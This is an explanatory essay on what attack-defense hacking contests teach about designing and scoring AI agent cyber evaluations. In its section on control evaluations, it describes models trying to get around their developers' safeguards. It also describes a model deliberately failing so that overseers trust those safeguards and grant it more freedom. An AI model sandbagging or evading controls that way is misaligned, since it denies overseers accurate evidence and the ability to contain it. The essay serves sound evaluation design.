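# What attack-defense hacking competitions teach about testing AI agents

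## How attack-defense competitions and AI agent evaluations work

An attack-defense competition is a hacking contest in which each team receives its own copy of the same computer services. Each team must keep its copy working and secure while trying to break into the other teams' copies. The services are small programs, such as a web forum or a mail server, and the organizers build security flaws into them. A team proves a break-in by submitting a flag, a secret string that the organizers placed inside the service and that an outsider can read only by exploiting a flaw. The organizers' software updates the scores at short intervals over hours or days.

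In an AI agent evaluation, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands tries to carry out a task on its own while a program records how far it gets. When the task is to break into a system or protect one, the test's builders face much the same problem as contest organizers. The entrant tries to score points, and the easiest points to score may have little to do with skill. Contest organizers have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, with entrants who find holes in systems for fun.

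### Puzzles and live opponents

Most "capture the flag" contests have no live opponent. In the puzzle-style form, which players call Jeopardy after the quiz show, the organizers publish a set of separate problems, such as a file to decode or a remote server to break into. Each solution yields a flag, which the team submits for points. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, note that no team can affect how a puzzle's server performs for another team. Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of iCTF*, compare the puzzles to a take-home test.

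Attack-defense contests are rarer. Vigna and colleagues counted 8 interactive contests among the top 50 on CTFtime, a website that lists such events. They are hard to run because the organizers have to build and watch a whole network, a team can knock services offline by accident or on purpose, and a failure on the day may waste months of work, since the players have by then seen the flaws. Large skill gaps between teams are another difficulty, and they affect how to read the scores. Janse van Rensburg and Baker note that the strongest can take over early and shut the others out, and that some teams may finish the contest without one successful attack.

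The format took its present shape at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that has held a capture-the-flag contest since 1996. Accounts of the early contests differ, perhaps because they describe different years. *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* (Doupé, Egele and colleagues, 2011) describes a single shared machine that everyone attacked at once, with the points for each service going to whoever broke it first. Cowan, Arnold and colleagues, who played in 2002, write in *Defcon Capture the Flag* that in the years just before, teams brought their own well-prepared servers, with no rule about what those servers had to do. These servers were easy to protect because they didn't have to do anything useful, so there were few break-ins and low scores, and judges handed out "style points" for creative attacks.

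In 2002 a new group of organizers, the Ghetto Hackers, gave every team a CD with the same system on it, riddled with flaws. Their score server awarded nothing for a machine unless the services on it worked. They had a consultant's job in mind: a customer has a big website with live traffic, the staff who understood it have left, and the customer wants it secure without turning it off. Teams could still move the services to a machine of their own, as Cowan's team did with a hardened version of Linux, but that machine had to do everything the original did. (Attackers in that game planted their own flag on the victim's server. In later games they steal the victim's.)

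Once all teams had the same system, none could do well by bringing a server with nothing on it to attack. Cowan and colleagues argue that having every team both attack and defend under one set of rules also removes disputes over whether an attack was within scope. Such disputes followed the security exercises they knew from DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which one side attacked and the other defended.

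### One round

A game has many rounds, also called ticks. At RabaCTF, a small event in 2026, a round lasted two minutes. The example below follows a round with three invented teams, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The service, an example from Vigna and colleagues, is a simple social network where a user logs in with a name and password and sets a status that only that user can read.

At the start of the round, the organizers' game server creates a new user on each of the three copies and sets that user's status to a new random string, which is the flag. The attackers may know the username, and therefore which entry to target, but only the organizers have the password.

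A program called the checker then uses each service as a customer would. It logs in with the password, reads the status back and tries some ordinary functions. The organizers of ENOWARS, another attack-defense contest, stress in their guide that the game server never exploits anything and gets the flag legitimately, using a token that the other teams lack. In *CTF Gameserver*, the software behind a contest called FAUST CTF, one component keeps track of the current round and the flags to place, and another connects to the teams' machines. Vigna and colleagues disguise the checker's visits as traffic from randomly changing teams, because a defender could otherwise serve the checker and turn everyone else away.

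Meanwhile, Alder has found that the page that displays a status skips the password check if the request arrives in an unusual form. Alder writes a short program that sends such a request and runs it against both opponents. Birch has not noticed the flaw, so its copy returns the flag, which Alder submits to the organizers. Cedar noticed the flaw and hurriedly installed a patch a few minutes ago. The patch refuses every request to read a status, so it blocks the checker's legitimate login as well as Alder's attack.

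The organizers then award points, under rules that vary a great deal between competitions. In this example, a team gets a point for each flag it steals and a point for each of its own services that worked and whose flag wasn't stolen.

| Team | What happened | Attack | Defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Stole Birch's flag; own service worked and kept its flag | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Birch | Service worked, but lost its flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
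| Cedar | Kept its flag, but the service failed the check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Birch and Cedar have the same score, although Birch missed the flaw and Cedar found it but botched the repair. Alder earned its defense point without patching its own copy, because nobody attacked it. *A New Order for a New Era*, by Order of the Overflow, a group that used to run the DEF CON contest, describes rules that awarded a defense point only in rounds where attacks had succeeded. Alder would still have earned its point under those rules, since the attack in circulation was its own.

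Then the next round starts with new flags. Alder's program earns another point against Birch and keeps working until Birch repairs the flaw, so finding a flaw an hour earlier can be worth dozens of flags. Flags soon expire. RabaCTF accepted them for five rounds, and teams in iCTF, an academic contest, have a couple of rounds to submit them, according to its 2021 player guide. Birch can also score with an attack it did not invent, by finding Alder's request in its recorded network traffic and sending a copy back to Alder, whose own service still has the flaw.

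RabaCTF also ran a machine that belonged to no team and whose flags were worth nothing. Players tested their attacks on it.

### The competitions

DEF CON's contest is the best known of these events. Between 8 and 20 teams reach the final, according to fuzyll's *The DEFCON CTF VM*. CTFtime lists the 2026 qualifier as a puzzle-style contest in May, and the finalists played for three days in August. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, reports that a new rule in that final let teams win back part of the points for lost flags by recovering those flags from recorded traffic. Other contests tend to copy DEF CON, and the Order of the Overflow credits it with introducing the puzzle board and the qualifier.

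The iCTF is the academic counterpart. The University of California, Santa Barbara has organized it since 2003 for student teams that connect from around the world, and it grew from 7 teams in 2003 to 123 in 2013. *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions* (Childers, Boe and colleagues, 2010) describes how the editions up to 2007 followed the DEF CON pattern before the organizers experimented with other designs. The March 2026 edition included security tasks that involve AI agents, which ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) calls agentic challenges.

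Locked Shields is a yearly exercise run by NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn. Each national team defends its own copy of a large simulated network against a single attacking team that the organizers assemble. The defenders do not attack one another, so it is strictly a defense exercise. It is relevant here because the organizers control the attacks and can try to give every defender the same ones.

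The Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's competition for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help, comes closest to an AI evaluation. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes it from the organizers' side. In the 2015 qualifier, each system received 131 unfamiliar programs and had 24 hours to return repaired versions, along with proofs of vulnerability, which at that stage were inputs that made the original program crash. The systems did not attack each other. Instead, the organizers ran the tests, using reference attacks from the programs' authors as well as the entrants' own. Seven machines went on to the 2016 final, an attack-defense game of 96 rounds in which all the attacks came from opponents. The final used 82 challenge sets, each made up of one service and its flaws. Opponents proved only 20 of the 82 vulnerable, so most of the services never faced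 a successful attack.

### The parts of an AI agent evaluation

Teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge spent years building programs specialized for that one competition. Today, an AI agent usually starts from a general language model, which needs several other components before it can be tested on a hacking task.

By itself, the model can only read and write text. A surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, extracts each command the model writes, runs it, and returns the output so the model can write the next one. On a long task, this cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The scaffold often does more. For example, it may drop old output when the record grows too long for the model to read, or assign several copies of the model to different parts of the problem. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, just as a contest result depends on both the players and their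 tools.

The environment consists of the machines, files and network that the agent can act on. For a hacking test, it can be a single puzzle from a Jeopardy-style competition. A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network where the agent has to get through a sequence of machines to reach a goal. Childers and colleagues built a similar network for human players in 2008. Each of 39 teams got a private copy of the four-machine network, so teams couldn't interfere with one another. A team began at a web server and could go through either of two other machines to reach the last, which held a virtual bomb to defuse.

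The scorer measures what the agent achieved. If the agent has to find a flag, the scorer can be a few lines of code that compare two strings. On a range, it may count the steps the agent completed. Scoring defense takes more work, because the scorer has to attack the repaired program and check that it still works, as the organizers of the Cyber Grand Challenge did with every entry.

The last component is the token budget, which caps how many tokens the agent may use in one attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The budget limits an attempt much as the clock limits a contest, except that evaluators can set it at any level and pay for what the agent uses. Its size affects the result, because an agent that runs out of tokens one command short of the flag scores zero, the same as an agent that made no progress, unless the scorer gives partial credit.

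Agent evaluations generally differ from contests in two ways. First, evaluators can reset the environment and run the same model on the same task fifty times, whereas human players remember what they saw the first time. Second, most agent evaluations have no other entrant. Even in a control evaluation, where the model under test tries to get around its own developers' safeguards, those safeguards are usually fixed before the run starts. Unlike the scores of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the model's score then doesn't depend on who else entered, but nobody in the test is inventing new attacks either.

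### Validity and artifacts

Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. An artifact is a part of the score that comes from how the test was built rather than from the ability it was meant to measure.

On the first day of the 2002 DEF CON game, a Friday, Cowan and colleagues' team broke into other teams' servers all day but earned no points for it. A break-in counted only while the attacking team's own server passed the score server's checks, and theirs failed until late that night. They began Saturday in sixth place out of eight and finished the weekend in second, so anyone who took Friday's scores as a ranking of attackers would have badly underrated them. The organizers had a good reason for the rule, which was to keep teams from fielding only attackers and neglecting their own server. Friday's score was misleading as a measure of attacking skill alone, but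 about right as a measure of whether a team could attack while keeping a service running.

Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range built so far by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This is strong evidence that the models can carry a long attack through that particular network, but poor evidence about which is the better attacker or how much harder a network either could handle. Two models that both reach the end of a range score the same on that measure, however much their abilities differ, because the builders stopped adding difficulty there.

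## Deciding what the result must show

Competition organizers have to name a winner by the end of the event. An evaluator usually wants to estimate how often a model can do a task, or to bound what it could do with more time, better tools or a more determined user. A test designed for one of these purposes may work badly for another, so the evaluator should decide what claim the result must support before choosing between puzzles, a cyber range and a live opponent.

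### A fair ranking can be a poor estimate

Suppose Model A succeeds at a certain break-in in 30% of attempts and Model B in 20%, and a contest gives each model one attempt. The contest is fair, since both face the same task under the same conditions. But in 56% of contests both models fail (0.7 × 0.8), and in another 14% the weaker model wins (0.2 × 0.7). A real attacker could try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, for Model A and about 89% for Model B. Anyone deciding whether to release these models needs to know that both will probably get in if someone keeps trying, but the most likely result of the contest, a tie at zero, would suggest that neither will.

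Rankings also reflect things unrelated to ability. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest for people and AI agents that the authors' group, Palisade Research, held in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles but finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd because the rules broke ties by speed. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude came 30th, reports that the researcher in charge was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. With a punctual start, it would have come 22nd, eight places higher.

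How impressive a rank is depends on who counts as a competitor. The best agent in that contest was in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) relays a company's claim that its agent finished ahead of more than 99% of human participants. To judge such a claim, readers first need to know how many of those participants seriously played.

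Many puzzle contests use dynamic scoring, in which a puzzle is worth fewer points the more teams solve it. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) notes that the puzzles AI cannot solve therefore still decide who wins. This keeps the ranking useful for organizers, but it makes the points harder for an evaluator to interpret, because a model that solves the same ten puzzles earns a different number of points when it competes against different teams. A record of which tasks the model solved, and in how many attempts, is more useful to the evaluator.

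### Four claims

Most conclusions that people draw from these tests fall under one of four claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

| Claim | Format | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Puzzles for a single skill, a cyber range for a long attack | A success that the model achieved by itself, on a task that resembles X |
| The model cannot do X | The same formats, but none is enough alone | Good reason to think that better tools or more attempts would not help |
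| The model beats people | A live competition | Similar conditions for both, and a known field of people |
| A safeguard holds against the model | Head-to-head play | An attacker who adapts to the safeguard and really tries |

The first claim is the easiest to establish, because a later failure can't undo a success. RAND, a US research institute, gave a set of hacking puzzles to people who could consult the chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a program through which Claude can run commands, solved every one of the same puzzles in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It was given simple instructions, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

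The success must be the model's own. In the RAND tests, one model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, solved the AI Security Institute's hardest range, but a setup error gave it a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The type of task matters too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends hacking puzzles for testing whether a model can create new attacks, and question-and-answer tests for measuring how much it knows about security. A high score on the question-and-answer tests is only weak evidence that a model can create new attacks.

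A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, bad instructions or too few tokens. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and Petrov and Volkov collect cases where it changed the result. On a test by Meta, the success rate at exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, rose from 5% to 100% after another group modified the agent. On a set of hacking puzzles, five weeks of work on the agent raised the score from 40% to 92% with the same model, GPT-4o.

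Palisade also underestimated AI agents in its own contest. It chose 20 puzzles hard enough that it expected AI to solve about half, judging by how its own agent had done on older tasks. That agent solved 14, and outsiders entered agents that solved 19. One of those outsiders had spent about 500 hours designing an agent, and another had spent 17. A week later, in a much larger contest, three of Palisade's agents solved five, three and two of the 62 puzzles, while another team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the puzzles required connecting to an outside machine, which Palisade hadn't built its software to do. Someone who saw only Palisade's entries would have concluded that AI agents were very bad at this contest.

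Petrov and Volkov propose prizes for whoever gets the best performance from a model. The result then depends less on one team's assumptions, but the best teams may not enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialize in AI hacking, and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited did enter.

No amount of elicitation proves that a model can't do something, so a negative finding should state the conditions of the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, limits its claim to the capabilities observed, which "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This leaves open whether such attacks might succeed with another agent or a larger budget.

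Claiming that a safeguard holds means claiming that attackers can't get past it. Running a list of known attacks shows only that the safeguard stops those attacks. Head-to-head play tests the claim much more closely, because the attacker can study the safeguard and change approach when something fails. The strength of the evidence still depends on the attacker's skill.

To judge whether a model beats people, evaluators sometimes rely on how long a task takes a human expert instead of testing people alongside the model. The AI Security Institute calls such measures inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A live competition avoids this problem by giving people and models the same tasks at the same time. But evaluators now also have to check whether the human competitors are using AI. EPFL (2026),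 a Swiss university, banned language models from the final of its contest, LakeCTF. Without such a rule, a "human" baseline may consist largely of people running agents.

### AI entrants in human competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025. Two were defense events, in which each team protects a network while the organizers' attackers try to break in.

| Competition in 2025 | What teams did | Claude's result |
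|---|---|---|
| Western US collegiate defense qualifier, February | Defended a network for 8 hours | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | Solved puzzles aimed at high school students | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 solved |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Solved puzzles | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 solved |
| Western US collegiate defense final, March | Defended a network for 16 hours | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Solved expert puzzles | Solved none |
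| DEF CON qualifier, April | Solved expert puzzles | Solved none |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June | Solved puzzles | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 solved |

At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and stood fourth, then solved only two more in two days. A one-hour contest with the same puzzles would have made it look like one of the best entrants. Scores of zero are also less informative than they seem. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams, so the result shows that the easiest puzzle was too hard for Claude but not by how much.

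In the defense events, Claude and the students did not compete under the same conditions. At the qualifier, attackers went after Claude less aggressively than they went after the human teams, but Anthropic had mistakenly given it an outdated tool for running commands. At the regional final, Claude had better tools and didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce that part of the students' setup. One server played an aquarium animation at every login. The fish, drawn in text characters, used up the amount of text Claude could take in at once, and the automatic summary that followed left out that Claude had been trying to log in. It never got onto that server. This failure would not have been visible in a ranking, and knowing about it was perhaps more useful to Anthropic than knowing that Claude came sixth.

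Claude returned in 2026 as a team of 30 to 40 agents and came fifth of nine in the same regional final. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes the event from the attackers' side. The AI team kept its services running less well than most student teams. It answered a huge number of the organizers' business requests, apparently more than all the other teams combined, but the judges found over half of the answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete. It again skipped the tasks that needed physical equipment.

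At the national final in April, up to 32 agents finished seventh of eleven against teams of eight students, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Each team had its own two to four attackers (qweary, *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, 2026), so a team's place partly reflects which attackers it got. These events are decent evidence that AI agents could compete with good student teams in the spring of 2026. They can't support a more precise comparison, and newer models have come out since.

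The largest comparison is in Hack The Box's August 2026 brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, which reports that teams using AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the data come from NeuroGrid, a contest held in November 2025.

NeuroGrid had 36 puzzles in nine subjects and ran for 72 hours. Of the teams that tried at least one puzzle, 120 used AI agents and 958 were human-only. People supervised the AI teams, and the amount of help they gave could vary. 0ca, whose agent came fifth, solved nothing by hand but watched for agents that gave up and prompted them to try something new (*Neurogrid CTF*, 2025).

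Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives a second headline figure from the same contest, a solve rate only 70% higher for the AI teams (27% against 16%). Part of the difference between the two headline figures arises because the lower one covers only teams that solved at least one puzzle (87 AI teams and 441 human teams). Including the other teams raises the ratio from 1.7 to about 2.7.

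The rest probably comes from how Hack The Box took the average. It calculated a ratio for each puzzle and averaged the ratios, so a puzzle that hardly any human team solved can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve one puzzle, while 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 8, which average 4.6, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about a quarter higher. Neither headline is wrong, but a reader who sees only "3.2 times" will probably think the AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times as high.

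Among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69, while the AI teams were about four times as fast on the puzzles they solved. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team 32. (With eight times as many teams, the human side also had more chances to produce an exceptional one.)

The bigger problem is that nobody assigned teams to use AI or do without it. If skilled and well-equipped teams are more likely to bring agents, some of the advantage comes from the people. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, but agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. The August brief warns that this pattern doesn't prove agents caused the stronger results. To measure what AI adds, the organizers would have to assign it to teams at random.

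### What attack-only tests leave out

Puzzles and ordinary cyber ranges measure how well a model attacks. Sperisen and colleagues argue that AI may also be making defenders better, which a test without defenders can't show. A model that breaks into a passive network in an hour might fail against a company whose AI spots the intrusion within five minutes. They want evaluations with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. The AI Security Institute came to a similar view because it expects that ranges without defenses will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

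The argument is strongest when the claim is about AI's effect on security as a whole. To measure that, an evaluator needs four versions of the same exercise, with AI on neither side, on the attacking side only, on the defending side only and on both. Otherwise a change in the number of break-ins could come from either side. At the March 2026 regional final, Anthropic was supplying Claude to the defenders, and qweary asked it to supply the attackers too because the experiment would otherwise be lopsided. Four of the eight student attackers then used qweary's AI tool, which allowed a partial comparison with the other four, but the published comparison consists of impressions. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a more formal experiment, had AI agents attack and defend in live matches and found no significant advantage for attack once defenders had to keep their services available.

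Sperisen and colleagues concede that the tests RAND proposes cost far more to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that fails may have met an unusually strong team, and next year's model will meet a different one, so the results are hard to compare. Also, many real targets have nobody watching them. RAND's own researchers expect unskilled people to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already, and an attack-only test is about right for those systems.

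Better defense is also far from certain to cancel out better attack. The think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had helped defenders on balance so far. But its report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that the most powerful AI is expensive to run, and that defenders may not be able to afford it for every system they own, while an attacker can spend the whole budget on one. A defended range with a single small network would not show this problem, because the defender has only one thing to protect.

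So attack-only tests are still the right way to show that a model can carry out an attack, but using them to predict how many attacks will succeed is misleading.

### When the model is the attacker

In a control evaluation, the attacker is the model that the safeguards are meant to contain. The developers want to use the model for real work, such as writing software, but can't rule out that it would do damage if it got the chance. They need to know whether the safeguards would stop it if it tried.

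The result must show both how much harm the safeguards prevent and how much useful work the model still gets done. Either is trivial to maximize alone, by switching the model off or by removing the safeguards. Cedar's patch, which refused everyone, had the same defect as switching the model off. Suppose one safeguard stops 99% of harmful actions but lets through only 60% of the useful work, while another stops 90% of harmful actions and lets through 98% of the work. Which is better depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the work is worth, so evaluators should report both numbers even if they also combine them into a score.

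So far, a control evaluation looks much like an attack-defense competition, with useful work in place of availability. But in a competition every team both attacks and defends, and all teams run the same services, so an easy flaw is an opportunity and a danger for everyone. In a control evaluation one side attacks and the other defends. The evaluators decide what each side knows, how long it gets and what counts as a success, so they can easily favor one side without meaning to. This raises again the disputes over scope that Cowan and colleagues described.

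A single failure also has different consequences. A contest team that loses its flag in 5 of 100 rounds has done very well, but a safeguard with the same failure rate may have allowed something that nobody can undo. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a single success, and the result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

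Finally, prizes and pride usually make contest teams try their best, but a model may not be trying. The reason may be harmless, as when one of qweary's agents began refusing every attack task in the middle of the regional final. But a model working against its developers might also fail on purpose, so that they trust the safeguards and give it more freedom. The score would be the same as if the safeguards had stopped it. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that the model tried its best before they can treat a failed attack as evidence that the safeguards work.

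## Writing the scoring rule

A scoring rule is the formula that turns measurements of attack, defense and availability into points. Availability is how well a defended service still works for legitimate users. Entrants who know the rule will do whatever earns the most points, so a carelessly written rule can make the event test something nobody meant to test. The organizers of the Cyber Grand Challenge had to get their rule right in advance, because the competing machines submitted far too many programs for anyone to judge by hand.

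### The Cyber Grand Challenge formula

The obvious way to score a defense is to attack the repaired program and see whether the attack still works. But a program that does nothing at all is perfectly secure, so the organizers had to measure availability too. They also wanted to reward machines that could find flaws, and they called this part of the score "evaluation". For each program, as Price and colleagues explain, they multiplied the three numbers:

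score = availability × security × evaluation

An entrant's total was the sum of these scores over all programs and, in the final, also over all rounds. The organizers defined the factors differently for the two events.

| Factor | Qualifier, 2015 | Final, 2016 (each round) |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, but 0 in a round when the machine replaced its program |
| Security | 1 + ½(R + C), or 0 if R is 0 | 2 if no opponent's attack succeeded, otherwise 1 |
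| Evaluation | 2 for proving a vulnerability in the original program, otherwise 1 | 1 + the share of opponents successfully attacked |

R is the share of the organizers' reference attacks that the repaired program stopped. C is 1 if the program stopped every attack that other entrants submitted, and 0 if any worked. A repair that stopped half of the reference attacks but failed to stop another entrant's attack had a security score of 1 + ½(0.5 + 0), or 1.25. A repair that stopped no reference attacks got 0, even if it stopped every attack from other entrants, because the organizers worried that a team might register fake rivals whose attacks it knew how to block.

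The organizers chose multiplication to signal that all three parts mattered and that excelling at one would not be enough. The value of improving one part therefore depends on the machine's scores on the other two. In the qualifier, proving a vulnerability in a program doubled the machine's score for that program. This added 2 points if the machine's repair was perfect, half a point if the repair was equally secure but had an availability of 0.25, and nothing if there was no repair.

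The factors did not matter equally, though. A machine that couldn't defend scored nothing, but one that couldn't attack lost only half of its possible points, because Evaluation never fell below 1. The organizers set this minimum so that they wouldn't shut out teams that had built only a defense.

### Four imaginary entrants

To check the rule, the organizers worked out what four simple strategies would score. The table below adds a fifth, in which a machine switches its service off. It also includes a column with the scores if the organizers had summed the qualifier's three factors instead of multiplying them. The last column is for a two-team final in which the opponent does nothing.

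| Strategy | Qualifier | Same factors, added | Final, idle opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: repairs and attacks | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Defense only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Attack only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 3 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Does nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Switches the service off | 0 × 2 × 1 = 0 | 3 | 0 × 2 × 1 = 0 |

The qualifier's rule did what the organizers wanted. Balanced play earned the most, defense alone earned something, and the other three strategies earned nothing. If the rule had added the component scores instead, an entrant that did nothing would have earned 40% of the maximum, and one that switched off its service would have tied with a skilled attacker.

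Multiplying the three factors can give very different entrants the same score of zero. A machine that found every flaw but repaired none of them scored the same as a machine that never ran. That is acceptable when the aim is to choose finalists that can both find and repair flaws. But a zero doesn't show how well a model attacks, so an evaluator who wants to know that should publish the three factors as well as their product.

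### Why doing nothing paid in the final

In the final, attack-only play earned 4 points instead of 0, and doing nothing earned 2 instead of 0, the same as defending. The security factor caused the change. The organizers expected machines to keep replacing their programs and thought the reference attacks would probably stop working after the first round, so they relied on opponents to supply the attacks. As a result, a program with all its original flaws got full marks for security as long as nobody exploited them.

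How much this matters depends on how well the opponents attack. Suppose all 82 challenge sets had run for the same number of rounds, and a machine that did nothing had been successfully attacked in every round on the 20 sets where opponents proved a vulnerability. It would still have averaged (62 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 82, or about 1.76 points per service per round. A perfect defender that never attacked could have earned at most 2.

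Even the 2 points for defending are too generous, because the two-team example leaves out the points lost by installing a repair. A machine that replaced a program scored zero on that service for a round. The organizers meant this to imitate the harm of real downtime and to discourage constant replacement. If the evaluation factor is 1 and attacks succeed in *h* of a service's *r* rounds, leaving the service alone earns 2*r* − *h* points, while installing a perfect repair at the start earns 2*r* − 2. So a repair raised the score only if it prevented successful attacks in more than two rounds, and most services had none to prevent.

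One finalist nonetheless replaced all but three of its services, apparently without regard to whether anyone had attacked them. Another generally waited for a break-in before repairing a service, which was the better strategy under this rule. But at the last minute its team had removed the code that reacted to faulty repairs, so the machine left broken services in place. Price and colleagues conclude that repairing only in response to attacks would have scored higher. They also suggest that using reference attacks in the final could have given the machines more reason to repair programs and shown spectators more clearly how well they did it.

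The rule also didn't penalize failed attacks. Machines could launch up to ten attacks per round at each service of each opponent, and a few teams launched generic ones whenever they had nothing better. One team's machine guessed at the secret data it was supposed to steal, and once it guessed right. If a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, a machine that makes ten per round against each of six opponents for 50 rounds has about a 26% chance of at least one success. Failed attacks also gave the target more traffic to analyze and made the real attacks harder to spot.

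### Adding points, and choosing the weights

Many competitions add points instead. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025), a collection of security tests for AI agents that includes 20-minute attack-defense matches, does the same. Each machine holds two flags. The user flag, which an attacker can read after getting into an ordinary account, is worth 100 points, and the root flag, which requires full control of the machine, is worth 200. A program checks each service every 60 seconds. The owner gets 13 points if the service works and loses 5 if it doesn't, or 10 if a flag is missing or altered.

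A root flag is worth 200 points, or about 15 rounds of uptime at 13 points each. But an agent that fails a check loses 18 points, because it misses the 13 it would have earned and takes a 5-point penalty. An agent that breaks its own service for 11 rounds to get a root flag therefore comes out 2 points ahead. If the service stays broken for 12 rounds, the agent ends up 16 points behind.

The next table gives an agent's points for one service over a match that lasts the full 20 rounds.

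| What the agent does | Flags | Uptime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both flags and protects its own service | 300 | 260 | 560 |
| Takes both flags and ignores its own service, which keeps running | 300 | 260 | 560 |
| Protects its own service but never attacks | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| Takes both flags while its own service is down | 300 | −100 | 200 |
| Switches its own service off | 0 | −100 | −100 |

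A team loses no points when its flag is stolen, so protecting a service adds nothing to its own total. Defense helps only by denying the opponent flag points and the outright win that a team gets for taking all of the other side's root flags. This makes CAIBench's points a reasonable way to decide a match but a poor measure of defensive skill. Ties are also hard to interpret, because two agents that did nothing would tie at 260 points per service, though Sanz-Gómez and colleagues take the many ties in their matches as a sign that the agents were about equally capable.

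Two other features of the rule can change the result even if the weights stay the same. One is the length of the match. The flags stay the same throughout and each counts only once, while uptime points keep accumulating. Over eight hours, a service that always worked would earn 6,240 points, so the 300 points for flags would be a small part of the total. An evaluator who gave newer models more time would therefore make the test depend more on uptime and less on attack. The other feature is that an outright win ends the match, so a slower winner can score higher by collecting uptime points for longer. In a match with one machine per side, an agent that takes both flags at minute 5 finishes with 365 points, and one that needs until minute 19 finishes with 547.

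Locked Shields, the NATO defense exercise, also adds points, and its organizers chose the weights to discourage teams from protecting their systems by taking them offline. Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022) write in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* that, for this reason, uptime should be worth at least as much in total as defending against attacks. If each is worth 1,000 points, a team that goes offline gets only the 1,000 for defense, while a team that stays online and loses 60% of its defense points still has 1,400.

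However, the condition has to hold for each service separately, and equal totals do not guarantee that. If a team can lose 100 points to attacks on its mail server while the server's uptime is worth only 40, the team should switch the server off if it expects to lose more than 40 points to them.

A total score can also hide how a team earned its points. Mäses and colleagues compare three Locked Shields teams with very similar totals. Two kept their services running well but let in more attacks, and the third did the opposite. Graders in the exercise used to award points directly, on a different scale for each task, so 1,600 points (out of 3,200) could be a worse performance than 350 (out of 360). Now they grade every task from 0 to 12, and software multiplies each grade by the task's importance.

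That separation is worth copying in AI evaluations because it lets anyone who disagrees with the weights apply their own. Take the two safeguards from the discussion of control evaluations. The stricter one stops 99% of harmful actions and lets through 60% of the useful work, while the other stops 90% and lets through 98%. If the evaluator scores each safeguard by a weighted average of its two percentages, the stricter one wins only when stopping harm carries more than about 81% of the weight. Someone who thinks the harm would be catastrophic could easily choose a higher weight, while someone who thinks it would be a nuisance would choose a lower one.

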